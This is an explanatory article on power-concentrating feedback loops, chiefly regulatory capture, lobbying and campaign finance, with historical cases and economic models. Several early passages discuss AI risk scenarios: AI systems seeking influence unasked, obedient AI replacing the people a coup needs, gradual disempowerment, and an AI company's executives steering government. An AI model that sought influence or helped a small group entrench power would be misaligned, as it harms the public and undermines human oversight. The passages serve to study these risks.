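# Power-concentrating feedback between AI-driven systems and political institutions

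## What is a power-concentrating feedback loop?

A power-concentrating feedback loop is a process in which an actor's resources bring it political influence, that influence changes rules, and the changed rules bring the same actor more resources, some of which it can use to gain more influence. Economists and political scientists have traced versions of this process in medieval monarchies, chartered trading companies and modern corporations. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls the corporate version the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. More recently, researchers concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence have asked whether AI companies, governments equipped with AI, or AI systems themselves could enter a similar loop, and whether the usual checks on it would still work.

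### A telephone monopoly

In 1990 the Mexican government sold a controlling stake in Teléfonos de México (Telmex), the national telephone monopoly, to a consortium led by the conglomerate Grupo Carso. Telmex's new operating licence barred competitors from long-distance and international calls until August 1996. According to the OECD (1999), the stated purpose was to give Telmex time to extend its network and to cut long-distance prices while raising local ones. Six new carriers started up on 1 January 1997. By the end of that year they held 18.8% of the domestic long-distance market and 31.6% of the international one, a fast gain by the standards of other OECD countries.

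Telmex's privilege did not fully expire on schedule. Wyckoff (2012), in *OECD Review of Telecommunication Policy and Regulation in Mexico*, described a fixed-line network that was still a monopoly in practice across most of the country, and an incumbent whose share of the mobile market had no parallel in the OECD. He put much of the blame on the *amparo*, a procedure that let a company ask a judge, as many times as it liked, to suspend a regulator's decision until a court had ruled on it, sometimes years later. New entrants used the procedure too (the carrier Avantel filed an *amparo* in 1998 over the fees it paid to connect to Telmex's network), but delay most helps whoever benefits from the status quo, and Wyckoff thought the incumbent had the strongest reason to file.

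*Estimation of loss in consumer surplus resulting from excessive pricing*, a study for the OECD, puts the harm to Mexican consumers at $129.2 billion over 2005–2009, about 1.8% of GDP each year, by modelling the prices and subscriptions Mexico would have had with more competition. The OECD stressed that the estimate is not the profit or sales of any one firm, so it shows what customers lost through weak competition and only hints at how much the incumbent had available to spend on defence. Some of that spending is public. When the OECD published its review, América Móvil, by then Telmex's parent company, assembled a group of academics to assess it and sponsored the journal issue that carried their opinions, according to Competition Policy International's *Bringing in the Academic Support Troops*. A year later Mexico began a reform that, according to the OECD (2017), closely followed the review's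 recommendations and brought substantial progress.

The Mexican case shows how a company defends a strong position better than it shows how a company buys one, because the 1990 monopoly had a public purpose that may have been sincere. Zingales's example of buying one is the English East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back, supposedly for a few years. It kept extending the monopoly through lobbying and bribes, until 1813 for most goods and until 1833 for tea.

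### The four links

The loop has four links: resources, influence, rules, and resources again. A break in any of them stops power from concentrating.

First, the actor needs resources to spare for politics. A firm in a fully competitive market has little left after paying its costs. Zingales argues that market power gives a firm both profits to spend on politics and more to lose if a government turns against it.

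The resources must then yield influence, which means they must change what officials decide despite what opponents do. This influence is a form of political power, the ability to get collective decisions made, blocked or kept off the agenda, even against opposition. Political power is either de jure, granted by formal rules such as a constitution that gives a parliament votes, or de facto, drawn from money, organisation, information or force. A company usually has no de jure power, so it relies on de facto power, and cash is only one source of that. Zingales points to the unspoken promise of a later job for a helpful official, which works only if the official expects the firm to be around to honour it.

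Next, the influence has to produce a lasting, binding rule. An institution here means a lasting rule or body that constrains what people and organisations may do, such as a statute, court, agency or electoral system. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, explain why the powerful change institutions instead of just demanding favours. De facto power is often short-lived because crowds go home, armies disband and rivals grow rich. Nobody can hold a future ruler to a past promise, either. A group that is currently strong therefore tries to write its advantage into the rules that will assign power in future.

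Finally, the rule has to return more resources to the same actor than that actor spent on winning and defending it. If competitors share the benefit, or lawyers and lobbyists absorb it, the actor gains no further advantage. The loop gain is the amount of further advantage that one unit of advantage produces after a full turn of the loop, and it determines whether an advantage keeps growing or levels off.

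Acemoglu and colleagues set out the whole circuit as a model with two slow-moving quantities, political institutions and the distribution of resources:

- political institutions today → de jure power today
- distribution of resources today → de facto power today
- both kinds of power today → economic institutions today → distribution of resources tomorrow
- both kinds of power today → political institutions tomorrow

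They call the scheme simplistic, but unlike the telephone example, it shows that power can feed back into power by two routes. One runs through money, by way of property rights, licences and other economic institutions. In the other, those who hold power directly change who will hold it next. Each route can also substitute for the other. In *Persistence of Power Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson model a landowning elite that loses de jure power when a country becomes democratic but can make up for it by investing more in de facto power, for instance in lobbying. A reform that blocks one route may only lead people to use the other more.

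A power-concentrating feedback loop can form without anyone wanting to rule. An optimisation-driven actor is one whose behaviour is selected, trained or managed to score well on some measure. Examples include a firm managed for profit and an AI system trained to earn reward, the numerical score that developers use to shape its behaviour. A profit-driven firm will defend a favourable licence as long as doing so is profitable, whatever its managers think about politics. Whether AI systems are subject to a similar pressure is a separate, empirical question.

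### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback is negative when a change sets off reactions that counteract it, and positive when a change makes further change in the same direction more likely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the oil price as an example of negative feedback. A sharp rise leads people to save fuel and drill new wells, and the price falls again. Negative feedback also occurred in Mexico, where high charges attracted new carriers and eventually led the legislature to pass reforms.

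Pierson illustrates positive feedback with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and the process repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Early draws change the proportions most. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, adding one shifts the proportion of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the mix settles down, anywhere from nearly all red to nearly all black. Positive feedback therefore makes the effects of early luck permanent, but it does not have to end in monopoly.

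In politics, unlike in the urn, some players can change the rules. Pierson argues that actors with authority may use it to alter the rules in ways that increase their own power, so that small differences between groups widen dramatically over time. This process may end in lock-in, a state in which a rule or distribution of power persists because the means of changing it have become weak or too difficult to use. The Mexican arrangement was durable but not locked in, since a legislature was still able to undo it.

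Loops also differ in who gains. A licence that keeps out competitors favours a single company, while a low tax on profits favours every owner of capital. The low tax leaves each firm about where it was relative to its rivals, so each has a reason to let the others pay to campaign for it. Loops that favour a whole class can have very different results from loops that favour one actor. In Acemoglu and colleagues' account, medieval kings seized property and defaulted on debts, and the wealth they controlled kept them in power. In seventeenth-century England, growing trade enriched merchants and landowners until they could field armies that defeated the king. This group, still a minority but far broader than a royal court, used the victory to secure property rights and move de jure power to Parliament, and rapid economic growth followed.

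Both patterns appear in forecasts about AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a class-wide mechanism in which automation moves income from workers to owners of capital in general. It also describes how a single developer might pull far ahead of all others if its AI systems improve their own successors.

### Three outcomes

People use "concentration of power" for at least three outcomes, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

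Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Theories differ on how this comes about. It can happen while elections, courts and the rest of the government work normally. Evidence of capture should include a record of what regulators decided, a standard for what the public interest required, and signs that the industry caused the difference. Lambert (2015), whom Zingales cites, found regulators 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobby. This is the right kind of comparison, but banks that lobby may differ from other banks in other ways. Bad outcomes alone are weak evidence of capture. For example, the OECD attributed Mexico's poor telephone service to both the incumbent's relentless conduct and a dysfunctional legal system, and only the first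 counts towards capture.

A small group may gain control of a state through a coup, through the slow removal of democratic checks, or because a company takes over the work of government. The East India Company, for example, was the effective ruler of Bengal by 1764. The useful evidence about this outcome is the history of coups and failed democracies, and facts about who commands the army, the police and, increasingly, the AI systems that work for them. Lobbying records have little bearing on it. 80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature ones almost never suffer coups, which is fairly reassuring. But past plotters needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and the worry is that obedient AI systems could replace those people. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set a demanding test for the worst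 case: AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, the group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Humans may also lose influence to AI systems without any person gaining it, as organisations hand over one decision after another because the systems are faster or cheaper (some researchers call this gradual disempowerment). Relevant evidence would include the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of tax revenue that comes from AI companies, how often people overrule automated decisions, and experiments on whether AI systems seek influence without being asked to. Disempowerment, in which most people lose effective influence over the economy and the state, can result from rule by a few people or from dependence on AI systems, so a finding that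 most people have lost influence would not show who or what had gained it.

### Two literatures

Economists and political scientists who study institutions ask why rules differ between countries, who gains from them and why they last. They study change over decades or centuries by comparing historical cases, building formal models and looking for natural experiments. Acemoglu and colleagues use the division of Korea and the European colonisation of much of the world from the fifteenth century on as natural experiments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded them that year's Nobel prize in economics, concluded that colonial experience had a major impact on long-run prosperity, but conceded that the exact effect of institutional quality on income is difficult to quantify. Pierson wants political scientists to look for causes that long precede their effects, and he cites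 a study by Skocpol that followed large American voluntary associations from the 1830s onwards. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept more than 1% of the population as members for at least five decades.

AI safety research is younger and much smaller; 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled concentration of power. Researchers in the wider field study how advanced AI systems could do severe harm, whether by pursuing goals their developers did not intend or by serving a few people too well. Their methods include conceptual argument, experiments on AI models, expert surveys, and threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. One scenario from 80,000 Hours begins in 2029 with an invented company that automates AI research, and by 2035 the company's executives are steering every major decision of a powerful government council. Such a scenario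 can show how the steps in a feedback loop might connect, but not how often they would. Researchers usually look about ten years ahead, although the survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites gives longer timelines, with even odds that AI can automate all human tasks by 2047 and all occupations only by 2116. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that power could stay distributed because of commercial competition, or because a burst of AI progress stalls before one developer gets far ahead.

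## How do regulated firms come to influence their regulators?

Governments often adopt rules that favour firms over their customers, even though the customers outnumber the firms, often by millions to one, and almost every adult customer in a democracy has a vote. Economists first explained this by the time and money it takes to organise a group. Later explanations are based on what firms know, the jobs they can offer, the way officials come to see an industry, and how much governments need private investment. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but testing them requires different evidence.

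### Why five firms can outweigh 100 million people

The starting point is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which examines when individuals who share an interest will find it worthwhile to help pay for pursuing it. Suppose a rule moves $100 million from 100 million people to five equal firms, so that each person loses $1 and each firm gains $20 million. If an effective campaign for or against the rule costs $5 million, any one of the firms could pay for it alone and still gain $15 million. The public could match that spending for five cents each, but finding out about the rule would take most people more than a dollar's worth of time. Someone who keeps the five cents also benefits from any victory the others pay for, and five cents will not decide the outcome, so each person sensibly contributes nothing and no opposition forms.

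If the campaign cost $30 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but the five could pay $6 million each and keep $14 million of their $20 million gains. Each would prefer to let the others pay, but with only five firms, everyone can see who isn't contributing, and they can bargain. If the same total gain were spread over 10,000 firms, at $10,000 each, the bargaining would break down. A monopolist such as Telmex avoids this problem because it collects the whole benefit of its own lobbying.

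In *Collective Action*, a dictionary article that restates the argument, Olson (2008) writes that a small group or a "selective incentive" can make joint action possible. A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member has paid. American farm organisations, for example, deduct their dues from the rebates that farm co-operatives pay to members, and medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. The unemployed have nothing comparable to offer or withhold. Olson concludes that collective action tends, overall, to favour people and firms that are already well established.

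Olson's best evidence is that he knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers. Read strictly, his argument implies that no self-interested member of a large group would ever contribute without some special inducement. Elinor Ostrom recounts that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". It is too strong, since some people do give money to consumer and environmental groups. But the explanation of producer influence requires only that large groups raise far less than their stake would justify.

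### Regulation as something industries buy

Olson's argument explains which groups will lobby, and *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) explains what they ask for and what they offer in return. It treats regulation as a good that industries demand and political parties supply. A party needs votes and resources, and an industry can provide both through campaign contributions, fundraising, jobs for party workers and efforts to sway other voters. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten groups working to elect a replacement. The voters protected by these refusals have little at stake in any one of them and will mostly never hear about them.

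Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and legally enforced price-fixing. He thought control of entry was usually worth more than cash because it keeps the gains with the firms that won them. US limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckoned the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that new refiners would have arrived to claim a share of it.

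Stigler's statistical evidence was modest. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. Stigler predicted that limits would be looser where the average rail haul was long, where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. All three patterns appeared, and together the three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. However, a state that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones. Some individual rules are stronger evidence, such as those in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

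Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, using eleven occupations, including barbers and vets. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". He still claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary puts this overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article became the classic statement of capture theory, although the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article.

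He did see limits on what industries could obtain, and one of them is that a rule favouring an industry does not necessarily increase concentration. The largest firms can still lose ground to smaller ones, which also have votes and sympathisers. When the government shared out the oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

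### Why the regulator stops short

If industries bid and politicians sell, the winning industry might be expected to take everything. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at the University of Chicago, showed why a politician who wants votes would not allow it. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, wrote the politician's majority as

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

where N is the number of voters, n is the number who gain from a rule, f is the probability that a gainer supports the politician, and h is the probability that a loser opposes. Both probabilities depend on how much each person gains or loses. Support grows more slowly as the gains get larger, while opposition grows faster as the losses mount. The politician increases the transfer until the last dollar wins exactly as much support as it provokes in opposition.

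For a regulated price, Peltzman made the majority depend on the price p, which consumers dislike, and on the industry's profit π. At the best price for the politician,

−M_p / M_π = dπ/dp

where M_p is the change in the majority when the price rises slightly and M_π is the change when profit does. The left side is positive as long as consumers' displeasure costs any votes at all. The right side must then be positive too, which means that a higher price would still bring in more profit. The regulator has stopped below the monopoly price.

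A hypothetical example shows why even a regulator who favours an industry would stop short of the monopoly price. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and people buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, so profit is highest at $50. Raising the price from zero to $1 costs consumers $99.50 and gives the industry $99, nearly all of what consumers lose. Raising it from $49 to $50 costs consumers $50.50 but gives the industry only $1, which makes the last step to the monopoly price a very bad political bargain. A regulator who valued a dollar of profit twice as highly as a dollar to consumers would choose a price of about $33.

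But one who valued it twenty times as highly would choose $48.70, which hardly differs from the monopoly price. Peltzman conceded that his reasoning does not establish whether the compromise is more than trivially different from either extreme. It does predict that regulators will lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms, and that they will share out some of the gains when an industry's costs fall. He found a hint of this in earlier work by Stigler and Claire Friedland, who estimated that regulation had no effect on American electricity prices in 1912 but lowered them by about 10% in 1937.

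The restraint in Peltzman's model comes from voters who notice what they have lost, so firms can gain by making the loss harder to see.

### What firms know and officials do not

A regulator usually learns about an industry's costs and risks from the industry itself. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1991) bases a theory of regulatory capture on this dependence. In its model, a firm knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and a legislature relies on the agency's report.

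Suppose a utility's cost is either $60 million or $100 million, and Congress cannot tell which. To ensure the service keeps running, Congress must allow revenue of $100 million. If the true cost is $60 million, the firm keeps $40 million as a rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay. The firm would lose that rent if an agency discovered and reported the true cost, so it would be willing to spend up to $40 million on favours to keep the agency quiet. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting a low cost. It can also tie the firm's revenue more closely to its actual costs, which reduces what the firm gains from hiding them but also weakens its incentive to cut them. The threat of capture can therefore make regulation less efficient even if no official accepts a favour.

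Laffont and Tirole also rejected the idea that regulation goes to the highest bidder. An earlier version of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* explicitly departs from this supply-and-demand theory. In their model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed. An agency can withhold a fact to help a firm, but a group that wants the fact published is asking for something the legislature already wants. This result describes incentives and doesn't show how often agencies withhold facts.

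Firms can influence regulators by supplying too much information as well as too little. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that American law gives participants in rule-making good reason to submit more material than anyone needs, because neither Congress nor the courts require them to filter it. Procedures that lawmakers and judges designed for openness make this worse. An agency must consider every serious comment and may have to defend its answer in court, so it cannot ignore a thousand pages of technical objections. Wagner says only the best-informed insiders can follow the resulting decisions. In Olson's terms, each added page makes taking part more work, and a firm with $20 million at stake has reason to keep reading long after a volunteer has given up.

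### Jobs, threats and a shared outlook

Firms can also influence officials through the unspoken promise of a later job, as in Zingales's example. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a job can work better than a bribe because it is public. When a firm hires a former regulator, everyone still at the agency can see that it rewards leniency. A firm cannot build that reputation through bribes because it has to hide them. Firms can use threats in a similar way. A regulator who would prefer to serve the public may back down if a company is likely to sue or to complain to powerful legislators.

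Evidence about regulators' careers is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) cite a member of the Federal Communications Commission who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a vice-presidency at Comcast, which the commission regulates. Capture is plausible here, but firms also hire former officials for their expertise, and the commissioner may have believed in those decisions. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a violent argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The argument would be a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

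An industry may influence officials without offering them anything. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older, material theories of capture with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to think as the industry does. James Kwak, a law professor who developed the idea in Carpenter and Moss's volume, traced it to ordinary social pressures that lead people to adopt the views of those they identify with, those they regard as high in status, and those they meet often. A bank supervisor who spends her days with clever, well-paid bankers may come to accept their view of risk without realizing that they have influenced her.

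The idea of regulatory capture is older than the term. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission grew, the more it would incline to "take the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter is only one interested lawyer's prediction. They also expect an outlook shared by regulators and firms to help firms weaken rules more than it helps them build barriers against rivals. Every firm in an industry can argue that regulation costs too much, but a new barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

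### Power without lobbying

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would hold a privileged position in a market democracy even if it did not seek one. Voters punish governments for unemployment and falling incomes, but governments cannot order private companies to invest and hire, so they have to offer conditions under which companies will choose to. An official considering a tax or a safety rule will therefore think about how firms would react, even before any firm contacts them. This is structural power, the influence business has without lobbying because governments depend on its investment, services or expertise.

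Structural power is difficult to measure because it leaves few traces. An official may abandon a proposal before writing it down, and may have been right that the lost jobs would have hurt the public more than the rule would have helped. The theory also does not easily explain why business influence varies. Governments always depend on business, yet they impose taxes and regulations that businesses hate, and the same industry can win one year and lose the next.

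Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) offers an explanation for some of that variation. It compares political fights over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and argues that managers usually get their way on subjects that voters ignore. Legislators win no votes by mastering a dull, technical question, so they defer to the people who understand it, and journalists do much the same. Once the public starts to care, politicians have a reason to learn the subject and defy the managers, whose expertise and contacts then matter less.

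This fits Peltzman's equation well, since public attention raises h, the probability that losers will oppose. But attention is not random. Firms try to keep the public from noticing some subjects, and a scandal that draws attention to a subject usually changes what voters want as well as how closely they watch. A defeat for business after a scandal could reflect either change.

### Telling capture from its look-alikes

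There are so many possible mechanisms that a critic can find one to fit almost any decision. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, already thought the economists' version of capture theory promising but saw significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. Stigler had added to the problem by proposing that economists infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Nearly every law makes somebody richer, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed", as the economist Roger Noll put it in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote.

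Carpenter and Moss set a stricter, three-part test for regulatory capture. Someone who alleges capture must first define the public interest specifically enough that evidence or argument could show the definition to be wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from that standard and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

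Suppose an agency relaxes its limit on a chemical after the manufacturers ask it to. This is "capture" if the evidence favoured the old limit and the agency repeatedly decided otherwise, in appreciable part because the manufacturers set out to make it do so. If new studies showed that the chemical was safer than previously thought, the agency and the industry honestly agree. If the manufacturers pressed hard for a looser limit but the agency loosened it only as far as the evidence supported, they engaged in ordinary lobbying. If the agency misread the data without any help from industry, it made a mistake that happened to benefit the manufacturers.

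Few cases in the literature meet this standard. Stigler's strongest example of entry control was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulators generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they supervised. But Carpenter and Moss think it is still hard to prove that the airlines intended and caused the policy.

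Regulatory capture is harder to identify when the rules have real benefits. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Peltzman's later observation that the safety and effectiveness tests for new drugs, and the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, impose costs that large firms can bear far more easily than small ones. Many smaller banks closed or were sold. The surviving banks gained from the reduced competition, but under the three-part test that gain alone would not show that they had captured their regulators.

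Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that requiring intent will miss some real cases of capture. The best evidence of intent tends to be in company files, so the test is better at confirming capture than at ruling it out. It also excludes most structural power and much cultural influence, because nobody may have planned them. Requiring intent is reasonable when the word "capture" implies an accusation. But a study of feedback also needs to include unplanned influence, because a favourable rule brings a firm the same resources whether or not the firm schemed for it.

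### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss largely agree with sceptics that people allege capture whenever they dislike a rule, and they blame part of the problem on treating capture as all or nothing. They call capture strong when industry influence has done so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency. They call it weak when influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but left them positive. For example, if a rule could have brought the public net benefits of $10 billion, capture is weak if lobbying has cut them to $6 billion and strong if lobbying has made the rule do $2 billion more harm than good.

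This requires anyone who alleges capture to say what the rule would have achieved without industry pressure, and anyone who wants to abolish the rule to show that the public would be better off without it. In a review of the book, Wallach stresses how much depends on stating the public interest clearly. Two people who disagree about the value of clean air will still disagree about whether an air-quality agency has been captured, though they can at least see where they differ.

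Regulated firms can use their influence to weaken rules or to stop agencies from enforcing them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking agencies exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. Stigler's followers often concluded that the cure for capture was deregulation. That would make sense for strong capture that keeps out competitors, but if industry pressure led to a decision like the mortgage exemptions, further deregulation would give the industry more of what it wanted.

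In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. The studies they collected, mostly of American agencies, give this some support, but a set of selected cases cannot establish how common each kind of capture is. Their scale also measures harm to the public, not the industry's gain. By their definition, officials could write a rule entirely to please an industry and the capture would still count as weak if the public benefited overall. A weakly captured rule may therefore leave a firm with a great deal of money to spend on influencing the next rule.

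## How much policy does money buy?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million then, while the politicians they elected controlled hundreds of billions of dollars in spending and regulatory costs. If firms could buy policy with donations, they should have been giving far more. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) showed that the puzzle remained after three decades of growth in campaign spending. Candidates, parties and political organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry.

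The sugar industry is an extreme case. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 donation from sugar producers made a legislator almost certain to vote for their subsidy. He calculated that without such donations, the industry would have lost a crucial vote in 1985 by 203 to 210 instead of winning it by 267 to 146. The donations totaled $192,000, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over the next five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar donated.

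An investment that good should attract every firm with something to gain from government. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had no political action committee (PAC), the fund through which a company or union passes on voluntary donations from its managers or members. Existing PACs gave an average of $1,700 to a candidate when the law allowed $10,000.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that political giving is mostly a form of consumption, like giving to charity. Individuals supplied $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, at an average of about $115 each, which is too little for a donor to expect a subsidy in return. A group of 94 top executives of large corporations gave only about 0.05% of their pay, close to the share of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns. This explains most of the money but not the contributions of corporate PACs, which the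 researchers found usually behave like investors.

Campaign donations are also a small part of what firms spend on politics. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) put spending on federal lobbying at about $2 billion a year, compared with $500 million in interest-group donations per two-year election cycle. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of large American corporations' charitable giving may also be politically motivated, which would be 2.5 times their annual PAC contributions. Tullock's comparison therefore understated what firms spend, but even with these amounts included, the total is still far less than the value of the policies at stake.

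### Do donations change votes?

The simplest place to look for evidence that donations buy policy is legislators' recorded votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles that compared PAC contributions with votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes away from what the donors wanted.

They then ran their own test on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, scores each member from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most two points higher, while a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30 points. When they compared each member's scores across years, the association with donations disappeared.

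That last comparison matters because business gives to politicians who already agree with it, which makes donations look more powerful than they are. But donations can also look less powerful than they are. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that groups may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt. Even if the money works, these legislators will then look less loyal than safe supporters who received nothing. A legislator may also favour a potential donor because she hopes for a donation or wants to keep one from going to her opponent. Studies that count only money spent will miss this influence.

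Lobbyists are also likely to have the most effect while a bill is being drafted, months before the recorded floor vote, according to an NPR report (Overby, 2014).

Very close elections help researchers deal with the problem that companies choose whom to support, because luck largely decides which candidate wins. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch's *Quid Pro Quo?* used them to test whether a company's shares do better when a candidate it supported narrowly wins than when one narrowly loses. Share prices should reflect any profitable favour that investors expect, whether it is a vote, a contract or help with a regulator. The sample covered more than 2,800 corporations, according to the Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, and any benefit was too small to detect. The Council, an association for corporate political staff, has an interest in this result, but Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations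 Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* reports that it surprised the researchers.

This study is the best evidence against the idea that firms buy politicians through donations, but it measures what a firm gains when its candidate wins, which is not quite the same as what it gains by donating, because a firm whose candidate loses can still donate to the winner afterwards or hire a lobbyist who knows her. Also, a favour worth a few million dollars would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary movements of a large company's share price.

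### Access and connections

Kalla and Broockman tested the more modest idea that donors find it easier to get a meeting. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed the offices of 191 members of the House, all from one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local supporters of the ban. All these supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only 64 randomly chosen offices, describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". In emails to the other 127 offices, it called them "local constituents".

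About half the offices agreed to a meeting whether or not they knew about the donations, but senior people attended more often when the office knew. The member of Congress or the chief of staff, the most senior aide, took part in 12.5% of the offices that knew and 2.4% of the others. Those percentages represent eight offices and three, so the fivefold ratio is very uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

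The experiment probably understates what a large donor can expect, because the emails never claimed that the visitors had donated to the member they wanted to meet. But it shows little about policy, since only nine legislators signed up to the bill during the study, the same share in both groups. The result also may not extend to other officials. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, ran a field experiment with public-records requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors did better. However, local governments are legally required to answer records requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

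Firms that want more than one meeting with a legislator can hire a lobbyist the legislator already knows. Between 1998 and 2008, 56% of the revenue of American lobbying firms came from lobbyists who had worked in the federal government. Lobbyists often say that clients pay for their expertise, but this is hard to separate from their contacts because they acquired both in the same job. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by looking at what happened to lobbyists who had worked for a senator when that senator left office. They lost a contact but kept their expertise.

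Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. Their revenue showed no sign of declining beforehand, fell within six months of the departure, and was still about 20% lower after three years. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found larger falls when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee (36%) or the Appropriations Committee (31%), which handle taxes and spending. They found no significant fall when the senator had sat on neither.

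The sample included only 88 lobbyists who lost a connection to a senator, and the results for members of the House were weaker overall. More importantly, revenue measures what clients pay for a connection, not what they get for it. Experienced clients are unlikely to keep paying for something worthless, but corporations do sometimes buy useless advice.

### What lobbying returns

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax break. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let companies bring foreign profits back to the United States for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, compared the tax that companies saved, taken from their audited accounts, with what they spent lobbying for the provision. According to a press report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009),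 93 large multinationals spent about $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, which is about $220 for every dollar spent, or a return of 22,000%. The drug company Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and saved over $2 billion.

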